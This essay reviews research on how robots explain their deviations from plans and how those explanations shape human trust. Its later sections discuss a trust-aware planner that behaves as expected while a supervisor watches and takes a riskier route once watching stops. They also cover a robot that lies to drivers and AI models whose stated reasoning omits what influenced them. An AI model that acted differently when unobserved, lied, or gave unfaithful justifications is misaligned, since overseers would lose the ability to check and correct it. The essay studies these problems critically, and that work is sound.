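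The same justification could therefore succeed or fail depending on who deployed the robot. If Marie's robot told her to walk to the kitchen for the sake of her leg, she might believe it had her nurse set it up, but suspect another motive had it come from a company that saved money on home visits. In a laboratory, the deployer is in effect the research team, which participants have little reason to distrust. To test this, an experiment could keep the robot's words the same and change only the organisation that sent it.

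### What a focus group can and can't show

Focus groups are good at uncovering conditions that researchers have overlooked. A questionnaire designer might not think to ask how long a refusal should last, or whether the robot can tell that somebody is unable to get up. The discussions also reveal the words people use. Some professionals in the care groups talked about "capacity" and "non-compliant" clients, while an older participant objected to "being nagged at". A standard item on whether the robot acts in the user's best interest could miss that complaint, because a nagging robot may well be doing so.

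The focus groups can't show how common a view is. Bedaf and colleagues consider their participants representative of the general population, but 79% were women, recruitment relied partly on self-selection, and most had already taken part in the robot project. Some groups were also dominated by one speaker. Draper and Sorell more sensibly decline to count or generalise the views they heard in the same groups. It is also hard to interpret a group's silence on a topic. Carers raised the danger that a helpful robot would make users less independent, and the older people's groups did not. But facilitators had no fixed questionnaire, so the older people's discussions may simply not have reached the topic.

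A discussion also can't show what people do under pressure. It is easier to say that Marie must decide for herself than to watch her go without water. David and Paul had faced real decisions, but they described them afterwards, knowing how each search had ended. Milivojevic and colleagues made memory less of a problem by interviewing people just after the rovers had ignored their calls. Interviewing people who know the job just after a mock mission would have the same advantage, with more experienced participants.

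### One deviation, three reasons

A focus group could test justifications more directly by showing practitioners a single deviation and changing only the reason. Suppose a ground robot is searching one side of a valley for a missing walker and crosses into the next team's area. Participants see its track on a map and a short film that stops at the boundary. The robot then gives one of three reasons, all 15 words long:

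| Basis of the justification | What the robot says | What practitioners might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "I detected a warm shape across the boundary, so I am going to check it." | Could it be a deer, or one of our own searchers? |
| Priority | "I judged the next area to be more urgent, so I am leaving mine unfinished." | Who let it decide that, and who will finish its area? |
| Authority | "The control centre has reassigned me, so I am moving to the next area now." | Who gave the order, and why did nobody tell me? |

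Robot operators and search commanders would meet separately, since a volunteer may not want to contradict the officer who runs the searches. Before any discussion, each participant would write down what they would do in the next minute and whom they would tell. This would record views that people might not voice once a dominant speaker had spoken. The facilitator would then reveal one reason, let the group discuss it, and ask what would change if the robot had given each of the other reasons instead. Three reasons can come in six orders, so six groups of operators and six of commanders would cover every order once for each role. The total of 12 sessions is a little over half the number in the care study.

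The facilitator would avoid the word "trust" until a participant used it, and would withhold the outcome until the end. The group would then learn that the robot had found nobody and that the walker had been lying in the area it left. Participants who changed their minds would have to say whether they had learned something about the robot's judgement or were just reacting to the result.

Two researchers would code the transcripts independently and compare them with the private notes to see which opinions participants didn't voice in the discussion. The sessions might show, for example, that the robot's reason for deviating hardly matters to commanders unless the robot has warned the neighbouring team. A larger experiment could then vary that warning. The sessions wouldn't show which reason most operators prefer.

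## How can a robot work out what to say about its deviation?

In most of the experiments, researchers wrote the robot's explanations in advance. A robot in the field has to work out its own, and it may have detected dozens of changes since the briefing, most of them irrelevant to its deviation. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal, have developed ways to find the few relevant changes.

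### One task, two models

These methods start from the idea that a plan surprises someone when it is the best plan in the robot's model of the task but not in the person's. A model here covers the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will think tucking the arm is a wasted step. The one fact they are missing is that the robot can't safely move with its arm out. Describing how the software searched for a plan wouldn't help, because that would take the robot's model for granted.

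When people ask a robot "why?", they usually want to know why it did one thing (the *fact*) instead of another (the *foil*). A contrastive explanation gives only the reasons that apply to one and not the other. "I went to the riverbed to reach the drop zone" is true, but it doesn't explain why the robot didn't take the bridge, which also leads to the drop zone.

When nobody has said what they want explained, the robot needs to estimate what the person expected. In *Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators*, Reitter, Xu and colleagues proposed that a robot should explain itself when its path differs from the one a model of human thinking predicts the operator would plan. The model assumes that operators pick the straight line that brings them closest to the goal, repeat this from the end of that line, and backtrack if they get stuck. Because operators in this model don't search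 for the shortest path, even one with a perfectly accurate map could be surprised by a robot that found a better route. The paper describes an experiment comparing this method with constant explanations, explanations on request and no explanations, but reports no results.

### Take the expected route, or explain the other one

A robot that foresees a surprise can avoid it by doing what the person expects. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, call a plan explicable if people can easily understand it. They give the example of a robot that has to darken a room and finds that breaking the light bulbs is the cheapest way. In explicable planning, the robot chooses the plan π that minimises

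cost(π) + α × distance(π, the plan the person expects)

The weight α sets how much extra cost the robot will accept to avoid a surprise. With α at zero, it ignores expectations.

The distance between a robot's plan and what a person expects is hard to measure because the robot can't observe the person's expectations. Zhang and colleagues had people label each action in a plan with the task it seemed to serve, then trained software to predict the labels. An action that people can't label counts as inexplicable. In simulations, planning with these predictions increased the number of steps by an average of about 7% according to the paper's table, or about 10% according to its text.

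They then had 13 people watch recordings of a robot building towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy but looked the same as the rest, so the optimal plan could involve extra moves to avoid lifting one. People rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility on average, and the optimal plans 6.92. The test used only towers for which the optimal plan was likely to look odd, so the benefit would usually be smaller. People who saw an explicable plan also never learned that some blocks were heavy, so they would be just as surprised the next time the robot avoided one.

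Model reconciliation keeps the robot's plan and corrects the person's model instead. If *H* is the person's model and *E* is a set of corrections, the robot looks for the smallest *E* such that

cost of the robot's plan in (*H* + *E*) = lowest cost of any plan in (*H* + *E*)

The robot finds the fewest corrections to the person's model that would make its plan the best one in that model. Every correction has to agree with the robot's own model, which rules out deliberate lies but not honest mistakes. Because the plan has to beat every alternative in the corrected model, the explanation is contrastive even if the person never names an alternative.

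### The bridge and the riverbed

A small map shows how the two methods differ. All the travel times here are invented. The robot and the person agree on the goal, which is to reach the drop zone as soon as possible, but they have different maps:

| Route | Robot's map | Person's map |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 13 minutes, because a fallen tree adds 3 | 10 minutes |
| Riverbed | 8 minutes, because the river has dried up | Impassable |

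The robot has also noticed that a hut near the drop zone has lost its roof, which affects neither route.

Suppose each route has three legs and they share only the first. If distance is the number of legs the person didn't expect, the riverbed route scores 2 and the bridge route scores 0. The explicable planner compares

- bridge: 13 + α × 0 = 13
- riverbed: 8 + α × 2

If α is 1 minute per unexpected leg, the riverbed scores 10 and the robot takes it. If α is 3, the riverbed scores 14 and the robot takes the bridge. The choice changes at α = 2.5. A robot that takes the bridge travels five minutes longer to look normal, and still arrives three minutes later than the person expected because of the tree.

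Model reconciliation tries out what the robot could say:

| What the robot tells the person | Bridge on their corrected map | Riverbed on their corrected map | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | Impassable | Bridge |
| The hut has lost its roof | 10 | Impassable | Bridge |
| A tree has fallen on the way to the bridge | 13 | Impassable | Bridge |
| The river has dried up | 10 | 8 | Riverbed |

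The robot needs to state only one fact, the one Kox and colleagues had their robot announce. If the dry riverbed took 11 minutes instead of 8, it would still be the robot's best route, but the person would prefer the bridge because they think it takes 10. The robot would then have to mention the tree too. An explanation that is sufficient on one mission may therefore be incomplete on another.

The shortest explanation isn't always the best. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there may be several equally short explanations, and that people value them differently. A minimal explanation can also stop justifying the plan when the person learns something else. If the Fetch's user later hears that the robot must lower its torso before moving, but doesn't know that tucking the arm does this automatically, the plan will seem to be missing a step.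 Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model.

Finding the smallest set can also be slow. When the two models differed in three ways, their software took between 2 and 19 seconds on four test problems. With ten differences, it took between 48 seconds and almost two hours. They suggest a faster approximation, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot's plan is the best one in the corrected model. They also assume that the robot already has the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the software, which Reitter and colleagues' work gives reason to doubt.

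The robot can avoid some of the guesswork if the person names the foil. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a question such as "why not the bridge?" as an extra constraint on the planning problem. On the invented map, the robot would plan again with the bridge required and could report that this route takes 13 minutes instead of 8. It wouldn't need to know what was on the person's map. But the person would have to ask, and most people in the Minecraft pilot study never did.

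### Do people reason this way?

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same main title, tested the idea with students in a mock search-and-rescue task. In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot and justified their routes to a teammate whose map showed rubble in the wrong places. Without further instructions, most corrected every error on the map. When asked to use as little information as possible, most gave the same kind of minimal explanation as the algorithm. Some also compared the effort their route required with that of the alternatives, which the algorithm doesn't do.

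In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw a robot's route on a possibly outdated map, could give up a few points for an explanation, and earned points for judging correctly whether the route was the best available. After an explanation, they were right in the great majority of cases. This result is weakened by the fact that after a complete explanation, the right answer was always that the route was the best one. But people usually noticed when a partial explanation showed only that the route would work. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the game. Everyone had access to explanations, so the growth could have come from practice or from seeing the robot succeed.

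The same experiment shows that avoiding surprises can require a higher-cost route. The robot's lowest-cost routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Routes that already looked best on the commander's map cost 16 and needed none. Compromise routes cost 8.5 and needed one. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a planner that makes this trade-off while it plans. Even when the route was already the best on their own map, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time, probably because they found the route hard to check and mistakes were expensive.

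The robot may also be able to say less after it has acted, because anyone who has watched it drive through a corridor can work out that there was no rubble there. After a safe crossing, the riverbed robot wouldn't need to report that the river was dry, although it might still have to explain why it had avoided the bridge.

Many robots don't run on a planner that can be searched in this way. For underwater vehicles, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, asked an expert to explain the vehicle's behaviour while watching recorded missions, and turned the commentary into a tree of possible reasons. When an operator asks about a manoeuvre, the system checks the tree against the mission so far and lists the likely reasons with a confidence level for each. They tested three versions on 21 people who work with such vehicles. People felt they understood the vehicle better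 when it gave several short reasons than when it gave several detailed reasons or a single detailed one. Trust did not differ significantly, but with seven people per version, the test could have missed a large difference. The reasons also come from the expert's interpretation of the vehicle's behaviour, which may not match what the software did.

### When the facts are agreed but the priorities aren't

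Suppose the robot has told the person everything, and they now agree that the bridge takes 13 minutes and the riverbed 8. They also agree that the team has a one-in-ten chance of getting stuck in the riverbed. The robot's software treats getting stuck as equivalent to losing 30 minutes, while the person would put it at 100. For the riverbed, this gives

- robot: 8 + 0.1 × 30 = 11
- person: 8 + 0.1 × 100 = 18

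The robot prefers the riverbed to the 13-minute bridge, but the person doesn't. They would disagree as long as one put the loss at less than 50 minutes and the other at more. Learning more about the river, the tree or the hut would not settle their disagreement.

In principle, model reconciliation can handle this. Its models include goals and costs, and *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* points out that they could include preferences too. The robot could add "I treat getting stuck as a loss of 30 minutes" to its explanation, and its plan would then be the best one in the corrected model. But this only corrects the person's model of *the robot*. They can now see why it chose the riverbed and may still think it chose badly, so the robot has explained its turn without justifying it. It may even have lost trust, as the guide in the explosion experiment did when it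 admitted putting speed first.

The disclosure is still useful because the person now knows what to change. If they set the figure to 100 before the next mission, the robot would take the bridge.

### Reasons that cite rules

A robot can state its priorities more naturally as ranked rules. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a shopping robot. Its owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. One rule requires it to leave the shop with everything the owner wants, and a stronger rule forbids it to leave with anything it hasn't bought, so it buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

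When the owner asks why the robot didn't bring everything, the software checks whether the question's premise is true and whether the robot could have brought everything. It then works out what the robot would have had to do and which rules that would have broken. The robot answers that it could have left with both items, "but that would have broken more important rules". If asked, it describes the theft it would have had to commit and says why that would have been worse. When the owner asks why it bought the glasses, it says that buying the watch instead would have been no worse.

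The researchers tested these dialogues on 89 people recruited online. Some read the full dialogues. Others read a vague version, in which the robot said only that the alternative would have broken more important rules, or a literal version, which quoted the rules in clumsy, half-translated logic. People who read the full dialogues said they understood the robot and its decisions better than either of the other groups did. They also trusted it more to follow norms in a principled way than people who read the literal version (p = 0.004), but not significantly more than those who read the vague one (p = 0.060). The researchers nevertheless report that both comparisons confirmed their hypothesis about trust. The results clearly show that people trust the robot more when its justification is readable than when it is barely readable, but are only suggestive that they trust it more when it spells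 out the rules than when it alludes to them.

Hardly anyone objects to a rule against shoplifting, but at the river the person and the robot would disagree about the ranking itself. The robot could use this method to show the person its ranking, but not to justify it. A strict ranking also handles trade-offs crudely, because no amount of success on a weaker rule can excuse breaking a stronger one. A robot that ranked its partner's safety above speed would take the bridge even if the riverbed saved an hour and was almost perfectly safe. The system also assumes that the outcome of every action is certain, so it can't represent a one-in-ten chance of quicksand.

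### Answering only the question asked

Some robots run on software organised around beliefs (what the robot takes to be true), desires (what it wants to achieve) and intentions (the course of action it has committed to). Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how such a program can answer a contrastive question, which asks why it chose one action instead of another. The program stores its options as a tree, with goals branching into alternative ways of achieving them. To explain a single action, it collects the goals the action served, the conditions that made it possible, and the preferences that decided between the available options. To answer a contrastive question, it leaves most of what the two actions have in common out of the explanation.

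In Winikoff's example, a robot uses its own staff card to get coffee from a staff kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague called Ann was out of her office and that the robot preferred the kitchen to the shop. A contrastive answer, to "why didn't you get a colleague's card?", has only two of those parts, that the robot had its own card and that it preferred to use it. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, full explanations kept growing, but the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full one had more than ten parts.

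Winikoff then tested written scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. His analysis covers 104 people, split about equally between those who saw full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. Trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042). But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the robot had done the right thing than people who read none.

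This result is hard to reconcile with the riverbed experiment, in which the robot that explained its turn kept much more of people's trust than the silent one. The most likely reason for the difference is that the riverbed robot had visibly abandoned an agreed plan, so people needed an explanation. Winikoff's readers had no such plan in mind, and a long list of reasons may have given them things to doubt. If so, a robot should explain itself only when its actions would really surprise people, as Reitter and colleagues proposed.

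A contrastive explanation can also compare the robot's action with an alternative that people didn't have in mind. In one pancake scenario, the robot explained why it had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. People preferred the full explanation. Winikoff suggests that they had never expected a toss, and recommends letting people name the alternative they have in mind.

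### Earning trust on one route and spending it on another

A robot that works with the same person for months could follow the expected plan at first and take the cheaper one later. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, turn this into a decision rule. Their robot has a supervisor who watches some missions and may stop the robot if it does something odd. The higher the supervisor's trust, the less often they watch. If ω is the chance that they watch, the expected cost of a mission is

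(1 − ω) × cost if nobody watches + ω × cost if somebody watches

Trust rises when the robot follows the expected plan, or when it takes an unexpected route unobserved and the supervisor finds the job done. It may fall only if the supervisor sees the unexpected route. The robot chooses plans to limit the resources it uses over many missions, which usually means following the expected plan while trust is low and a plan that uses fewer resources once trust is high.

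On the invented map, suppose that a supervisor who sees the robot head for the riverbed stops it, and that the delay brings the mission to 20 minutes. If ω is the probability that the supervisor is watching, the riverbed route takes an average of 8 × (1 − ω) + 20 × ω minutes. Ignoring later missions, this is less than the bridge's 13 minutes when ω is below about 0.42. From their participants' choices, Zahedi and colleagues estimated that people watched 72% of the time at the lowest of four trust levels, and 64%, 52% and 23% of the time at successively higher levels. At those rates, the robot would take the riverbed only at the highest trust level and the bridge at the other three.

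The user study recruited 79 people, almost all students, to supervise a simulated robot in an office for ten rounds. In each round, they could watch the robot or label images for extra points, but they lost points if the robot failed while they weren't watching. Their map differed from the robot's, and on three of the four maps the robot's efficient route looked impossible to them. The trust-aware robot took the route they expected at the two lower trust levels and the efficient one at the two higher levels. Other groups had a robot that always took the expected route, always took the efficient one, or chose at random.

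By the last round, trust averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for the random robot (p = 0.032) and 0.39 for the robot that always took the low-cost route (p < 0.001). Trust grew faster with the robot that always did what was expected, but the difference was not significant. The total cost of that robot's routes and the supervisor's time averaged 3,170, compared with 156 for the trust-aware robot.

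That large reduction in cost depends mostly on one map. The robot's task changed with the supervisor's level of trust, and on the map for the highest level, the expected route had a cost of 500 and the alternative had a cost of 19. On the other three maps, the expected route's cost was at most about twice the alternative's. A robot that earned full trust by always doing the expected thing therefore had to keep taking the route with a cost of 500. The standard deviation reported for that robot's costs doesn't fit the reported test statistic, so one of them is probably a misprint. The researchers also excluded anyone who had watched three rounds or fewer, which the reported statistics suggest was about a third of the participants. These people left the robot unwatched most often, and the method depends on supervisors doing that.

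The larger worry is that the robot influences the supervisor's trust without giving them accurate information about how it behaves. The supervisor sees it take the bridge, concludes that it will keep doing so, and stops watching. The robot then takes the riverbed because the supervisor has stopped watching. Even if every crossing succeeds, the supervisor's trust rests on behaviour that the robot has given up. They have had no chance to object to the risk, and may not learn about the riverbed until the robot is stuck in the quicksand and calls for help.

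Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their method assumes that the robot's model is correct, and they see no harm in complete trust if it is. If the model might be wrong, they suggest adding a penalty for unobserved failures, so that the robot doesn't build up more trust than it deserves. This would help prevent overtrust, but the robot would still be deciding how much the supervisor should trust it, based on its own estimates of how reliable it is and how bad a failure would be.

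Their framework does allow a more open approach, because a route also counts as expected once the robot has explained it. During the early missions, while the supervisor is still watching, the robot could say that the river has dried up and explain how it weighs the risk of getting stuck. The supervisor could then correct the map or the priorities before looking away. The robot in the study never explained anything, so the study didn't test this. Zahedi and colleagues also leave open whether people care if a plan matched their expectations from the start or only after an explanation.

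## Can a convincing justification win trust the robot has not earned?

The supervisors in Zahedi and colleagues' study trusted a robot because of behaviour it later abandoned. People may also trust a robot that has just given them reason not to. In the best-known demonstration, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), researchers staged a fire alarm for people who had a robot guide. In half the cases, the guide had just lost its way.

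Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. On some runs, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. While the participant sat reading in the conference room with the door closed, smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, not to the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier.

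Thirteen people is a small group, but all of them followed the robot. If fewer than about 79% of people would follow such a robot, all 13 would do so less than one time in 20.

However, the experiment doesn't show that people ignored the robot's record. Everyone followed the good guide too, so the bad guide may have lost some trust, but not enough to stop anyone from following it. Taking its exit was also defensible, since the familiar route led back through the smoke.

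Sixteen more people took part in smaller follow-up experiments. For some of them, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For six, it later pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way, and most of those six did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette gave the total for all 42 volunteers in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016): 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment had followed it, so 11 of the other 16 must have too. The follow-ups are better examples of overtrust than the main experiment because the robot's direction was visibly poor, but the groups were tiny.

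### Did people trust the robot or the researchers?

*Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) defines overtrust as misunderstanding a risk by underestimating the possible loss, the chance that the robot will make a mistake, or both. By that definition, someone who follows a robot through smoke they know to be fake isn't overtrusting it, because they have correctly judged that a university won't let them get hurt.

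The main objection to the experiment is that people may have followed the robot because the researchers had told them to. A reader commenting on Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) suggested that the robot was standing in for the researchers' authority. The Georgia Tech team also thought the robot may have become an "authority figure", but they attributed this to the pressure of the emergency, and the participants' behaviour fits both explanations.

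Some details support the objection. According to Wagner's slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. Few noticed the exit sign, which means many of them weren't choosing the robot over the sign. Other details count against the objection. Participants said they trusted the robot, and some people kept following it after an experimenter told them it was broken. If they had been deferring only to the experimenter, they should have stopped following the robot at that point.

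The main experiment also had no group without a robot, so it can't show how many people would have gone to the back exit anyway.

Later work has not settled the matter. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, says that physical experiments intended to confirm or refute his group's simulations have had "mixed results". In the simulations, a robot's record clearly matters. The following percentages of people followed a robot that offered to lead them all the way out:

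| Robot's earlier guidance | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 75% | 45% |
| Mistakes | 60% | Under 12% |

When the robot only pointed the way to a second robot, between 2% and 27% followed. The simulations therefore don't support the general claim that people will follow any robot in an emergency. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) suggests that physical danger may itself increase overtrust, partly because a frightened person welcomes sharing the responsibility. The laboratory setting could equally explain the difference from the simulations, because participants there have met the researchers and know they are nearby.

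One way to avoid the objection is to test people who don't know they are in an experiment. Wagner's slides summarise a study by Booth and colleagues (2017), in which a robot asked students to let it into a secure building soon after a warning about security. When the robot said it was delivering food for a company, which didn't actually exist, about 80% let it in. When it simply asked, only about 20% of people on their own did. Of the 15 people who said afterwards that they had considered the possibility of a bomb, 13 had let the robot in. Nobody had told these students to obey the robot, and its false reason seems to have made a large difference.

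Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, describe a laboratory design that answers the objection that people follow a robot because they think the study requires it. Participants tour virtual university buildings with a robot. In the first building, the robot tells them they can explore freely and use any exit, and has them choose the way out. In the second, it makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. It then recommends hiding instead of leaving by a nearby exit, and finally heads for a distant exit near the gunman. In a comparison group, the robot announces that it will power down, so that the researchers can see what people do without its advice. Holbrook and colleagues say that participants take the crisis seriously and behave much like participants in earlier physical experiments, but they give no figures. The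 design can't make anyone believe the gunman is real, although the team is adding a suit that delivers mild electric shocks.

### What one sentence can do for a bad guide

People followed the Georgia Tech robot when it only pointed. The experiments by Nayyar and colleagues show how much a reason can add when people are otherwise reluctant to follow. Their robot had led people in a figure eight around some office cubicles, and 64% of people in pilot studies rated such guidance as bad.

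When the robot that had guided people badly said that it knew the closest exit, 44% followed it, although a crowd was running the other way. In Wagner's table, 45% followed a robot that had made no mistakes, also against the crowd. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but it suggests that people were about as likely to follow a bad guide that made this claim as a guide with a clean record. The claim was also misleading, since the two exits were equally far away.

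The empty reason, "because I am a robot", tested whether people would follow a robot that only sounded as if it were giving a reason. Langer and colleagues had found in 1978 that people often comply with requests that include this kind of reason, which they called "placebic" information. Nayyar and colleagues claim in their summary that even uninformative messages increase following, but they concede in their conclusion that the increase for this reason, from 12% to 25%, wasn't significant. With about 60 people per group, they could reliably detect only a rise to at least about 33%. It therefore remains unclear whether an empty reason makes people more likely to follow a robot. If it does, a robot could win compliance without giving a true reason.

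Participants didn't always believe the robot when they followed it. Although 47% said they had chosen to use its guidance, only 38% thought it would find an exit quickly, and only about 31% ended up in the corridor leading to its exit.

Wagner's design principles for evacuation robots call for an authoritative robot that uses emergency lights and forceful gestures and avoids long explanations. This design would save lives if the robot is right. But the lights look the same when it is wrong, so they raise trust whether or not the robot deserves it. Wagner's first principle is therefore that nobody should deploy such a robot until its developer has shown that it will do no harm.

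### The apology that left out the lie

In the evacuation studies, the robot was unreliable. Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, studied one that deliberately deceived people. They had 341 people online and another 20 in person drive a sick friend to hospital in a simulation. At the start, a robotic assistant warned that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised the driver to stay under the speed limit. There were no police. When participants asked why it had given them false information, they received one of five replies:

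| Reply | Did it admit the lie? |
|---|---|
| A plain apology for deceiving the driver | Yes |
| An emotional apology that begged forgiveness | Yes |
| An apology explaining that it had feared reckless driving from someone so upset | Yes |
| "I'm sorry" | No |
| A statement that they had arrived, with no apology | No |

None of the replies fully restored trust, but a bare "I'm sorry" restored the most. Rogers's explanation is that people assume false information from a robot is a malfunction, and an apology that doesn't admit the deception, though not itself a lie, leaves that assumption uncorrected. Among people whose robot admitted the deception, the reply that explained the motive restored the most trust.

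A vague apology would be the best choice for maximising trust, but it is the worst of the four for calibrating trust, because drivers who accept it will expect the sensor to need fixing and will go on believing what the robot tells them about its intentions. Drivers who hear the explanation learn that this assistant will invent facts when it thinks they are too upset to drive safely, and they can decide whether they want such an assistant.

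The lie also worked on many people before they found out about it. Of those who drove in person, 45% did not speed, and a common reason was their belief that the robot must know more about the situation than they did. The Georgia Tech researchers had offered a similar explanation for how people behaved in the smoke.

### Explanations that help people reject advice

Hearing a robot's reasons can also protect people from a bad robot. The clearest evidence comes from the two reconnaissance experiments that Wang, Pynadath and colleagues ran and Gurney and colleagues later reanalysed. In both, people played a game in which a robot advised them when to wear protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear always meant death. The gear always worked, but the game also rewarded speed.

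In the first experiment, people completed three missions of eight buildings each. Some worked with a robot that was always right, and others with one that was right 80% of the time because its faulty camera missed threats that only a camera could detect, such as a gunman. The robot either gave only its verdict, added how confident it was ("I am 78% confident"), or added what two or three of its sensors had found. People who worked with the less reliable robot made better decisions when its explanations were better.

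Suppose, with invented numbers, that four of ten buildings are dangerous and the faulty camera misses the threat in two of them. The robot calls eight buildings safe, but two of them would kill a participant without the gear. A participant who hears only "safe" has to accept a one-in-four risk or put the gear on every time. If the robot adds that its camera saw nobody but its microphone picked up a hostile conversation, the participant can wear the gear in that building and save time in the others. The explanation helps because it gives the participant the evidence, which the robot has weighed badly.

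A confidence figure is less useful if the robot hasn't detected its own fault, because it would still report high confidence about the gunman its camera couldn't see.

The second experiment had one mission of 45 buildings and a robot that learned from its mistakes. One group heard only the robot's recommendations, a second also heard the sensor readings behind them, and a third heard both of these and what the robot had learned. The third group followed its advice significantly more often and made significantly more correct decisions. They seemed to follow it more often when it advised going in *without* the gear, which can be fatal if the advice is wrong. Their better decisions are encouraging but don't prove that the explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

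### Telling information from reassurance

An explanation informs if it makes people more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice. It merely reassures if it makes them follow both more often. If the robot is right with probability *a*, and people follow its right advice with probability *r* and its wrong advice with probability *w*, the share of correct decisions is

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

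The table below uses invented percentages to compare a mostly reliable robot with a mostly unreliable one:

| Explanation | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Correct decisions if robot is right 80% of the time | Correct decisions if robot is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 62% | 46% |
| Reassures | 90% | 90% | 74% | 42% |
| Informs | 90% | 30% | 86% | 78% |

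A reassuring explanation from the reliable robot raises the share of correct decisions from 62% to 74%, although people get no better at spotting the robot's mistakes. A researcher who looked only at overall performance would conclude that the explanation had improved people's judgement. The same explanation from the unreliable robot lowers the share of correct decisions.

An experiment can separate earned trust from unearned trust only if the robot's deviations are sometimes wrong and the researchers report responses to the wrong ones separately. Participants also need a way to reject the deviation. The explanation must differ between right and wrong deviations as it would in practice, because an identical explanation can't help anyone tell them apart. Few of the experiments on deviation meet these conditions. In the riverbed experiment, participants heard the same reason however the crossing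 ended and couldn't refuse to cross. In Nayyar and colleagues' evacuation experiment, neither exit was wrong.

Testing whether an explanation helps people tell right deviations from wrong ones takes many participants. Suppose each person faces one deviation, either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and around 70% of people follow the robot. Researchers would need about 165 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that an explanation widens the gap between the rates of following right and wrong deviations by 20 percentage points. Giving each person several deviations would reduce that number, but people would then also start to learn from the outcomes.

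### Is the stated reason the real one?

All of this assumes that the explanation is what researchers call faithful, meaning that it describes what caused the robot's action. A faithful explanation can still be incorrect, as when a robot cites the dry ground its sensor registered and the ground turns out to be quicksand. If a software fault caused the robot to turn, its explanation that the river had dried up is unfaithful even if the river is dry.

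If a robot uses a conventional planner, engineers can build its explanation from the same data that produced its route. But when a language model controls a robot or a software agent, it can write a fluent reason for an action whether or not that reason influenced the action.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models' accounts of their reasoning mention what influenced their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Unfaithful accounts tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long explanation is not evidence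 of honesty.

Newer models have replaced both, and the percentages may not apply to them. Quizzes with planted hints also differ from missions, where a model may need to write out its reasoning to solve the problem, which leaves less room for causes it leaves out. Even so, the result means that a model's explanation of its own behavior can't be treated as a reliable measurement of what caused it.

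Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a model's internal computations and found a more innocent mismatch between what it did and how it explained itself. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add. A robot could likewise justify a deviation with the reason a sensible person would have had, even if nobody intended to deceive.

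Reasons that a model makes up to fit a robot's action would be especially persuasive, because they match what listeners consider a good reason. If the search robot said it turned because it had detected a hot coffee cup, but a model had made up that reason to fit the turn, people could not tell from the sentence alone.

Chen and colleagues' method suggests that engineers can test a robot's justification by replaying the mission in simulation with the cited fact changed. If the robot said it left the bridge route because the river had dried up, they fill the simulated river and run the software again. If the robot still heads for the riverbed, the stated reason probably didn't cause the deviation. The test can mislead when a robot had two sufficient reasons, since removing one would leave the action unchanged even though both were real. A model that responds differently on each run also needs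 many replays.

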